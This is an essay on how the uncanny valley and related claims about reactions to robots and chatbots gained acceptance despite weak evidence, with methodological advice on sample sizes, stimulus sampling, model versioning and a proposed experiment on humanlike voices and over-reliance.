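Reichardt had translated *shinwakan*, the word on Mori's vertical axis, as "familiarity". Karl MacDorman used the same word in 2005, when he translated the essay with a colleague at Hiroshi Ishiguro's android laboratory in Osaka. Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation* reports that they did it in an hour, between one and two in the morning, for MacDorman's own reference. He later called the result "sloppy", but researchers came to rely on it. The authorised translation replaced "familiarity" with "affinity" in 2012, after many of the early experiments were complete.

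How researchers translate Mori's word *shinwakan* affects what they measure. Bartneck and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that familiarity changes with experience, so an android could leave the valley simply because people had seen it often. Diel and colleagues add that familiarity cannot go below zero, as Mori's curve does, because nothing is less familiar than something completely new. Bartneck and colleagues consulted Japanese linguists, did not find *shinwakan* in any dictionary, and settled on "likeability". MacDorman told Live Science that he understood the word as the sense of a meeting of minds with another person, which would be harder to measure than familiarity or likeability.

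"Uncanny" is a loose translation too. *Bukimi* is closer to "eerie", but MacDorman kept "uncanny valley" in 2012 because the term was already widely used. Robertson argues that the word has led many writers to link Mori's idea to the psychology of Jentsch and Freud, neither of whom Mori mentioned.

Mori's version of the graph showed only a toy robot and a traditional Japanese puppet, one on each side of an empty valley. According to Robertson, MacDorman's redrawn version added an industrial robot, a healthy person and, inside the valley, a prosthetic hand. These additions match examples in the essay, so they don't distort the argument much, but they make the sketch look more like a set of plotted observations.

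### Blaming the valley for unpopular films

On 8 May 2001, the *Los Angeles Times* ran an article about *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, a film whose computer-animated characters were meant to look real. The article, as quoted by Wordorigins.org, called the uncanny valley "a phenomenon known to robotics researchers". The oldest study in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues dates from 2008.

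The article appeared two months before a *Rolling Stone* critic complained of coldness in the characters' eyes, in a review that Simply Psychology quotes. So a newspaper had offered the uncanny valley as an explanation before some of the reactions it was supposed to explain. Simply Psychology also cites similar complaints about the baby in Pixar's *Tin Toy* (1988), and about *A Christmas Carol* (2009) and *The Adventures of Tintin* (2011).

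These reviews are evidence that some critics disliked the faces, but not that the faces made a film fail. Audiences may also have disliked the story, and writers rarely cover realistic characters who bothered no one. MacDorman acknowledges that people have blamed the valley for box-office flops and studio closures only "anecdotally", and that researchers know little about how it affects enjoyment of a story.

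One of MacDorman's own experiments gives a reason for doubt. Participants played a patient talking to a doctor, who was either a real actor or a computer-animated copy of one. They found the animated doctor eerier but enjoyed the animated version more. The scene was interactive, so the result may not apply to feature films. The animation may also have seemed to respond to participants in real time, while the actor was plainly a recording. Still, the result shows that a character can be eerie without spoiling people's enjoyment.

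### Why the idea caught on

Mori's 1970 essay offered readers a simple graph, a memorable story about shaking an artificial hand and practical advice for designers. Each may have helped persuade people to accept the idea, but they were not enough by themselves, because hardly anyone took notice for 30 years.

The English translation was probably not the main cause either. Japanese readers had the original all along, yet Robertson found only four Japanese articles on the subject from 1970 to 2000, two of them by Mori, compared with 246 from 2010 to 2020. Of those 246, 78 were about Ishiguro's androids, and many of the others were duplicates. Google Scholar may miss many older Japanese articles, but the counts suggest that interest grew when there were lifelike machines and animated characters to apply the idea to.

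Vivid examples may have made the uncanny valley claim persuasive. People who have been unsettled by an animated face already know the feeling, and the uncanny valley gives it a name and an apparent explanation. But remembering one creepy character doesn't show that slightly less humanlike characters would have been more appealing, as the claim requires. This account of the claim's acceptance is plausible, but the publication record can't confirm it.

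Mori's graph may have helped the uncanny valley gain acceptance because it looks like data. Discover's *The Creepy Feeling in the Uncanny Valley* says that "Mori's graph shows that people tend to like humanoid robots", as if he had measured their reactions. His axes had no fixed intervals, and he told Kageki that he had meant the idea more as advice to designers than as a scientific statement. Some writers have treated the graph as evidence, but it may not be what convinced them. Researchers could test its influence by giving people Mori's argument with or without the graph and asking how strong the evidence seems.

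Loose definitions have also made the idea harder to refute. Diel and colleagues found that researchers had used ten ways of creating the figures, 39 measures of people's feelings and 14 indirect measures, such as reaction time. They also found seven definitions of the effect, only one of which is Mori's curve. Most of the others define the effect by a supposed cause, such as mismatched features or broken expectations. Under those definitions, a researcher can report an uncanny valley effect after showing people a face with odd eyes, without checking whether liking falls and then recovers as figures become more human.

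Mori had trouble applying his own idea. When Kageki asked him whether any robot had crossed the valley, he named the Japanese humanoid HRP-4C, then added that it might still be a bit eerie.

Even results that contradict Mori's curve have been named after it. Researchers who found that liking rose steadily called this an "uncanny slope", and others called a similar rise in familiarity a "happy valley". These names remind readers of the theory even when the data contradict it. The researchers still recognised that their results differed from Mori's prediction and published them, so loose use of the phrase has helped to preserve it more than it has protected the curve.

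The uncanny valley may also have been accepted because it was useful. Bartneck and colleagues speculated in 2009 that it was popular because it gave developers an "explanatory escape route". A studio whose characters put people off could blame a law of psychology instead of its animators. Bartneck and colleagues offered no evidence for this, and a fair test would have to compare how developers explain their failures and their successes. The valley's influence on design is better documented. Stein and MacDorman (2024), in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, write that it has guided robot engineers on how humanlike to make their machines.

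Many researchers also used the idea without testing it. Of the 488 publications that Diel and colleagues found in March 2021 with "uncanny valley" in the title, abstract or keywords, only 155 included a statistical test of the effect. Some of the rest were reviews or theoretical articles, which had no reason to include one. But a reader who sees hundreds of papers on the uncanny valley could easily assume that most support it.

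### How the limits disappeared from the citations

Simply Psychology calls the effect in the 2022 meta-analysis "large and reliable" and says the question of whether the uncanny valley is real is "largely settled". The second claim goes further than the paper does.

The page quotes the average accurately but omits that a check for publication bias lowered it and that the effect was smaller for near-human figures than for plainer ones. It also discusses whether the dip could be an artefact, so a student can find the question treated as both settled and open on the same page.

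The popular page is not solely to blame, because the paper's own abstract also gives the average without either qualification. MacDorman, a co-author, likewise wrote in 2025 that the meta-analysis had revealed a large effect, with no qualification.

This kind of loss is easy to document by comparing the texts line by line, but its influence on belief is harder to judge. The meta-analysis came out long after the uncanny valley had become famous, so simplified accounts of it cannot explain why people first accepted the idea, though they may help keep people confident in it now.

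### A theory with plenty of experiments

Unlike the uncanny valley, the theory that Computers Are Social Actors had experimental data from the beginning. Heyselaar judges that most research on humanlike software and robots builds on the theory, as do most applications of that research, such as robot tutors, customer-service chatbots and virtual therapists. Yet the direct replication of the politeness experiment came out only in 2023, 29 years after the original, and found no effect.

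The theory had critics much earlier. Paul Dourish, then at Apple's research laboratory, reviewed *The Media Equation* and found its conclusion "deeply troubling". One of his examples was an experiment in which people watched the same news and entertainment clips, some on a single television labelled for both and others on a "news television" and an "entertainment television". The second group rated the news more informative and the entertainment more enjoyable. Reeves and Nass concluded that people trust a specialist television much as they trust a human specialist.

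They also considered whether viewers were thinking of specialist channels rather than specialist sets, and ran another experiment that supported this explanation. But they then counted channels as "media" too, so the result still fit their theory. Dourish objected that the viewers might simply have known something about how television companies produce news. The word "media" was used as loosely here as "uncanny valley" has been elsewhere, since whatever people seemed to respond to could count as the medium.

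Dourish said he was questioning only what Reeves and Nass had concluded from their results. That was reasonable for a reviewer with no new data, but it meant that even a sceptical reader left the politeness result unchallenged. A repeat with more people might have shown whether there was an effect to interpret.

One documented reason for the long wait is that the theory predicted that time and experience would make no difference. Researchers may also have preferred to study new machines, or they may have treated the many related experiments as a substitute for repeating any one of them, but these explanations are guesses.

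Usefulness to designers may also have helped this theory gain acceptance. In their preface, Reeves and Nass mentioned the pleasure of seeing their work in Microsoft's products. Their main example was Bob, a home computer program that, according to Dourish, most people seemed to regard as an insult to their intelligence. Bob's poor reception doesn't refute the theory, just as a film's poor reception doesn't confirm the uncanny valley.

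### Are Japanese people unusually fond of robots?

Writers were explaining Japan's fondness for robots before anyone had established it by comparing countries. A 1983 article whose title translates as "Why the Japanese have no allergy towards robots" suggested that Confucianism might be responsible. Other writers pointed to Buddhism, in which objects may have spirits. In 2004, Frédéric Kaplan proposed that Japanese culture separates the natural from the artificial less strictly than Western culture does.

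Sabanovic (2010) describes Kaplan's work as an analysis of popular and traditional narratives, and Bartneck's team calls its central idea a hypothesis. But a Simply Psychology page for students cites Kaplan as having found that people accept humanoid robots more readily in Japan.

*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) gave a 14-question survey to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them university students. The groups differed significantly on only one of three scales, where the Japanese were *more* worried about how robots might affect society.

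Two years later, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) questioned 467 people from seven countries in a larger survey, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, and concluded that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. Their data are less clear, because about half the participants came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these fans liked robots more than the others did. Fans made up 60% of the Japanese sample but only 38% of the German one, so the overall averages overstate how friendly Japan is to robots compared with Germany.

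The paper also gives separate averages for fans and for people recruited at universities. The table's country and scale labels are in the wrong order, but the correct order can be worked out because the two groups' averages must combine to give each country's overall average. The results for Japan are below. Scores run from 1 to 5, higher scores are more negative, and first place means the least negative of the seven countries.

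| Attitude to | Japan, all participants | Place | Japan, university participants only | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with robots | 1.75 | 3rd | 2.04 | 3rd |
| Robots' influence on society | 2.63 | 3rd | 3.17 | 5th |
| Robots with emotions | 2.84 | 7th | 3.09 | 5th |

Without the Aibo fans, Japan is near the middle. Many of the gaps are also too small to mean much. On robots' influence on society, for example, the Japanese university group scored 3.17 and the British one 3.06, and the groups had only 54 and 29 people.

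The survey gives little support to the belief that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots, but it doesn't show that they are unusually wary either. In the full sample, they were significantly less negative about interacting with robots than the Chinese, German and Mexican participants. Someone who reads only the paper's headline conclusion would miss this, so the correction of a popular belief can be repeated without its qualifications, just as the belief was.

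Bartneck and colleagues suggested that the Japanese might worry more because they see more of robots and know their faults. But Robertson notes that most people in Japan meet humanoid robots only under close supervision, in places such as museums, showrooms and hospitals. Seeing robots in films, comics and news reports could still contribute to their worry.

Newer results are mixed. In two experiments with a total of 669 people, Japanese participants expressed more positive attitudes to robots than Dutch participants, but a test of automatic associations found no such difference. Kanya's 2024 diploma thesis from Vienna, *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, did not confirm Japan's reputation for being friendlier to robots. The belief has not held up as a general rule. Whether Japanese participants appear more positive depends on the question and the comparison country, and samples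 of students and Aibo fans do not reliably show what a whole country thinks.

### The case for taking an intuition seriously

Mori ended his essay by calling for an accurate map of the valley, and he didn't ask anyone to accept his graph as an established result. He told Kageki that he saw himself as the dog in a Japanese folk tale, which barks to show people where to dig. The idea succeeded by that standard, because its prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong and more than a hundred studies have since tested it in some form.

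Part of Mori's prediction was also right. The dip in liking across 182 faces is good evidence for it, and MacDorman cites a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues as reproducing the curve's shape with 251 full-body pictures of robots, rated by 539 people. Mori put the low point too close to the human end, but that mistake is understandable because he was an engineer with no data and no androids to look at.

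Designers also have to make decisions before the evidence is available. In 2005, a company planning a home robot could not wait ten years for a large study of robot faces. Following Mori's advice to keep the robot plainly mechanical would have done little harm if he was wrong, whereas a realistic android would have been expensive to build and might have frightened customers. The same advice would have done more harm to a laboratory that wanted to develop androids, which is why Bartneck and colleagues objected to it. Both could sensibly have treated the uncanny valley as a risk and checked for it with a prototype and a few dozen potential users.

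## What makes a finding about reactions to AI more likely to last

A company can find problems in one design by testing a prototype on a few dozen users, but such a test cannot establish how people react to humanlike machines in general. Researchers have often drawn general conclusions from samples of about that size. In their 2022 paper on replication problems in robot research, Leichtmann and colleagues reviewed nine meta-analyses on subjects such as trust, personal space and robot personality. The median sample size was between 21 and 37 people in the four meta-analyses for which they give one. Mara and colleagues cite a calculation that even 20 people per group are too few to show reliably that men are heavier than women.

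The meta-analyses also found that many articles left out averages or measures of spread, some used questionnaires that nobody had validated, and few explained why a robot's design should have the effect they predicted. Leichtmann and colleagues imagine a researcher with no theory who ends up reporting an effect found only in men over 52 living in Upper Austria.

Direct evidence on replication is scarce. In one case, a team that doubted its own study of 42 people repeated it three times: with a different robot and 140 people, with the same robot and 200 people, and online with 396 people. Most of the original results did not appear in any of the three repeats, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive.

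Leichtmann and colleagues recommend larger samples, preregistration, shared data and better-tested questionnaires. They also warn that researchers seeking larger samples may switch to cheap online surveys in which nobody meets a robot. Laboratories that own the same robot can share the work, as three did for the joint Simon task with NAO.

### A sample of one robot

Another common weakness is testing only one example of each type of robot. If researchers compare how much people like androids and humanoids by showing one group a single android and another group a single humanoid, any difference could come from those two robots and not from the types they represent. Adding participants does not fix this problem, but using many examples of each type, called stimulus sampling, reduces it.

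Take the typical spread of different people's ratings of the same robot as 1, and suppose that robots of the same type differ from each other by 0.5 in how much people like them. If each person rates one robot, the standard error of the difference between the types is

error = √(2 × 0.5²/*k* + 2 × 1²/*n*)

where *k* is the number of robots per type and *n* is the number of people per group.

| Robots per type | 60 people per group | 600 people per group | 6,000 people per group |
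|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

With one robot per type, the error stays at about 0.71 no matter how many people take part, but with 60 robots per type it can fall to about 0.09.

Adding participants can make a wrong conclusion more likely when a study uses only one robot of each type. Suppose people like androids and humanoids equally on average, and a study compares one android with one humanoid. An ordinary test that ignores differences between individual robots would give a significant result about 62% of the time with 60 people per group, and about 87% of the time with 600. A significant result would usually reflect a real preference between those two robots, but the researchers would be wrong to extend it to all androids and humanoids.

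Using too few robots also limits statistical power, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* points out. If the true difference between the types were 0.4, a study with ten robots per type could never have more than about a 40% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require at least 26 robots per type. The article recommends that replicators use new examples or add new ones to the old set, because repeating a study with the same pictures will reproduce any peculiarity in them. It cites research on whether groups take more risks than individuals, which relied almost entirely on one set of materials that later proved highly unrepresentative.

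*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes how sampling explained contradictory results about child witnesses. Some studies had found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, and others the opposite. Most had used one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues used 42 witnesses, 14 in each of three age groups, individual witnesses differed far more in credibility than the age groups did. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

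The spread of 0.5 between robots is an assumption, and the true figure depends on which robots are compared. In the ratings that Mara and colleagues pooled, the model of robot explained only about 4% of the variation in liking, so the spread among the usual laboratory robots may be smaller than 0.5. A set that included androids and odd prototypes would probably have a larger spread.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers often need only five to ten examples, not dozens, if they choose them to rule out other explanations and show the result for each. In one study he reanalysed, a confident pose seemed to make no difference on average to how often students chose Black partners from photographs (22% versus 23%). But students chose one of the men 47% of the time in a closed pose and only 13% in an open one, and the rates differed significantly between poses for about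 half of the people pictured, in one direction or the other.

How many robots a study needs depends on its claim. A few well-chosen pairs of robots can show that human-likeness, rather than size or expression, causes a reaction, but a study needs to test many androids to support a claim about androids in general.

### From one chatbot to "AI"

A study that compares one chatbot with one human adviser has the same problem as the study with one android, even if its title refers to "AI". Wells and Windschitl tested whether readers notice this problem by emailing psychology students and lecturers a made-up study in which passers-by gave directions to a man more often than to a woman. Some versions called the two people "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", and others gave their names. Respondents tended to overlook the problem unless the wording made it obvious.

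A finding about chatbots also sounds less general when it is worded to name exactly what was tested. "People trust AI less than doctors" becomes "People trusted this version of this chatbot, with these instructions, less than they trusted Dr Smith."

The problem is smaller when the same chatbot appears in every condition, as in experiments that compare a warm version with a neutral one, because the chatbot's general appeal affects both versions equally. But warmth may still work differently in different models. If it raises trust by 0.2 on average but the effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the true effect in any one model could easily be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6. Averaging across eight models reduces the standard error from this variation to about 0.07.

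Some recent studies use more than one model. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used ChatGPT in one study and Claude in the next. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned people to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o within a single experiment, which is better because the two groups then differ only in the model. Its ordinary and more flattering chatbots differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. But two models from the same company are a small sample of AI. Testing more models takes money and technical work, though perhaps less than testing more robots would, since testing the eight most popular chatbots would cover much of what people use.

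### What to vary and what to measure

A recent experiment on voices shows why four other practices matter. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, in a humanlike or machine-like voice, and chose again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the recommendation contradicted it and in 1.2% of trials where it agreed. The voice made no significant difference, even though participants rated the humanlike one as warmer and more trustworthy.

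A finding is more likely to last if the study measures behaviour as well as ratings. If Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had asked only about trust, they might have concluded that the humanlike voice would influence people more. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people may routinely check a chatbot's answers, however much they trust it, because checking is quick.

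Ratings can also reflect several causes at once. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, looked back at four of their own studies and found that drivers' scores for an in-car assistant often reflected delays and invented answers rather than the design the scores were meant to measure. They recommend logging such faults and asking people what they had expected.

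People's behaviour can reveal over-reliance only if researchers know which advice was right. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues are not doctors and did not score any diagnosis as correct, so they could not tell whether a change of diagnosis was sensible or foolish. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. People with one version of the interface followed its advice more often than people with another, both when it was correct (77.4% against 67.8%) and when it was wrong (64.6% against 56.2%). Tasks with known answers make this comparison possible, but they leave out much of what people use chatbots for, such as personal advice.

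Changing one feature at a time makes it possible to tell which feature caused a reaction. The two voices in the symptom experiment spoke the same words at the same loudness, but they came from different speech software. The humanlike one breathed audibly and hesitated, while the machine-like one was slower and lower in pitch. If people had followed one voice more, the experiment could not have shown which feature was responsible. Testing every combination of five such features would take 32 versions, although every participant would then provide evidence about all five. Changing a single feature can also sound wrong, such as when human hesitations are added to a flat robotic voice. Changing several features together can be reasonable, provided the conclusion is about their combined effect.

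A finding is more likely to last if the study covers the full range of human-likeness. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so the experiment is weak evidence about voices that could pass for human. A restricted range limited the meta-analysis of robot ratings in the same way. Covering the upper end is much cheaper with voices than with robots.

A finding is more likely to last if researchers repeat their measurements as people gain experience. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that a single ten-minute chat measures people's reactions after almost no exposure. Leichtmann and colleagues similarly doubt that the reactions of people who had met robots only in science fiction will last once robots are common. Following people for weeks is the only way to tell a lasting reaction from a novelty effect, and researchers should record how often and how long people use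 the machine. But some participants will drop out, and if the chatbots remember their users, two people in the same condition may be talking to chatbots that behave quite differently after hundreds of exchanges. Turning the memory off solves this problem but makes the interaction less realistic.

### When the model is no longer available

A commercial chatbot can also change or disappear before anyone repeats a study that used it. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) notes that replication becomes difficult or impossible once a company changes the system. Some of the clearest advice comes from software engineering, where *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to report the model version and publish the prompts. In the survey behind *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), missing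 prompts were the most common complaint in researchers' written comments.

Each kind of record solves part of the problem:

| What researchers keep | What it makes possible | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts and settings | giving another model the same instructions | make the other model behave in the same way |
| Every reply participants received | checking what people saw, and showing it to new people | answer a new participant's questions |
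| Model name, version and date | telling whether two studies used the same model | bring back a withdrawn model |
| The model itself, if its developer allows downloads | running it again years later | guarantee identical replies, or participants with the same experience of AI |

The first row is less simple than it may seem. One survey respondent worried that researchers fit their prompts too closely to a particular model. A prompt that makes one chatbot pleasantly warm might make another gushing. Researchers should therefore also save ratings of how warm or humanlike the original chatbot seemed, so that replicators can adjust a new model until its ratings match. Complete logs can also be hard to share, because people tell chatbots private things that researchers may have to remove first.

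Downloadable models are the safest choice for a study that others should be able to repeat exactly, but they may not be the models most people use. Where possible, researchers could run the same experiment on both a downloadable model and a popular commercial one. Later teams could then closely repeat the experiment on the same downloadable model and replace the commercial model with a current one.

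### A test of humanlike voices

The claim that a humanlike voice makes people over-rely on an assistant is a good candidate for such a test. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) cites several studies in which people were more likely to accept suggestions from a human voice than from a robotic one. The symptom experiment found no such difference, but each voice contradicted participants in only 162 trials, so the margin of error on the difference in switching was roughly 11 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter.

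Yazan and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting wrong answers from an AI. A test based on that definition could work as follows:

1. *Voices:* Researchers record 20 speakers of different ages and both sexes, and use a filter to make a plainly synthetic version of each recording. The words, speed, loudness and accent stay the same. Separate listeners confirm beforehand that the natural versions could pass for a live person and that both versions are equally easy to understand. In the symptom experiment, the humanlike voice was also clearer.
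2. *Assignment:* Each participant hears one speaker in one version throughout, so nobody can guess the purpose by comparing voices.
3. *Task:* Once a week for four weeks, participants answer 24 factual questions with four options each, hear the assistant's recommendation and answer again. They earn a little money for each correct final answer.
4. *Advice:* The assistant is right on 18 questions and wrong on six. When it is wrong, it recommends a wrong option that the participant did not choose, so each error is a chance to mislead them.
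5. *Outcome:* The main measure is the share of wrong recommendations that people adopt in the fourth week. The researchers also record how often people reject correct advice and how much they say they trust the assistant.

Participants would learn the right answers only at the end. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar debriefing, in which people saw the correct answers next to their own. The researchers also asked them whether they had looked anything up and promised full credit either way, which would be a sensible precaution here.

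Recorded advice lets researchers easily repeat the test after a model is no longer available, but it rules out real conversation. *HARP* (2026), which describes software for running chatbot experiments, treats this conflict between control and realism as a recurring problem in the field. A second, live experiment with several models could check whether the result also holds in real conversation.

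The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth knowing about. Suppose that is a rise of five percentage points in the share of wrong recommendations adopted, say from 45% to 50%. Suppose also that people's individual rates have a standard deviation of 22 points and that the effect of the filter varies by two points between speakers. With 800 people per version in the final week, the test would have about a 90% chance of detecting the rise. If 89% of participants finish, as in the four-week trial of friendly chatbots, the researchers should recruit about 900 per version. The total of 1,800 is more than 20 times the size of the symptom experiment.

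The researchers would preregister how they will interpret the result. The 95% confidence interval should extend about three points on either side of the estimate. If the whole interval is below five points, the result counts against the claim, at least for factual questions and recorded advice. If it includes both zero and five, the test is inconclusive. If it is entirely above zero, natural voices lead people to adopt more errors, and the size of the rise shows whether the effect matters in practice. The researchers would then check whether people also followed more of the correct advice, which would mean the voice made them more compliant in general.

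Plotting the results for each speaker would show whether a few unusual voices had produced the average. If a rise in the first week had disappeared by the fourth, that would suggest novelty had caused it. If people said they trusted the natural voices more but adopted no more wrong answers, the claim about over-reliance would still have failed.
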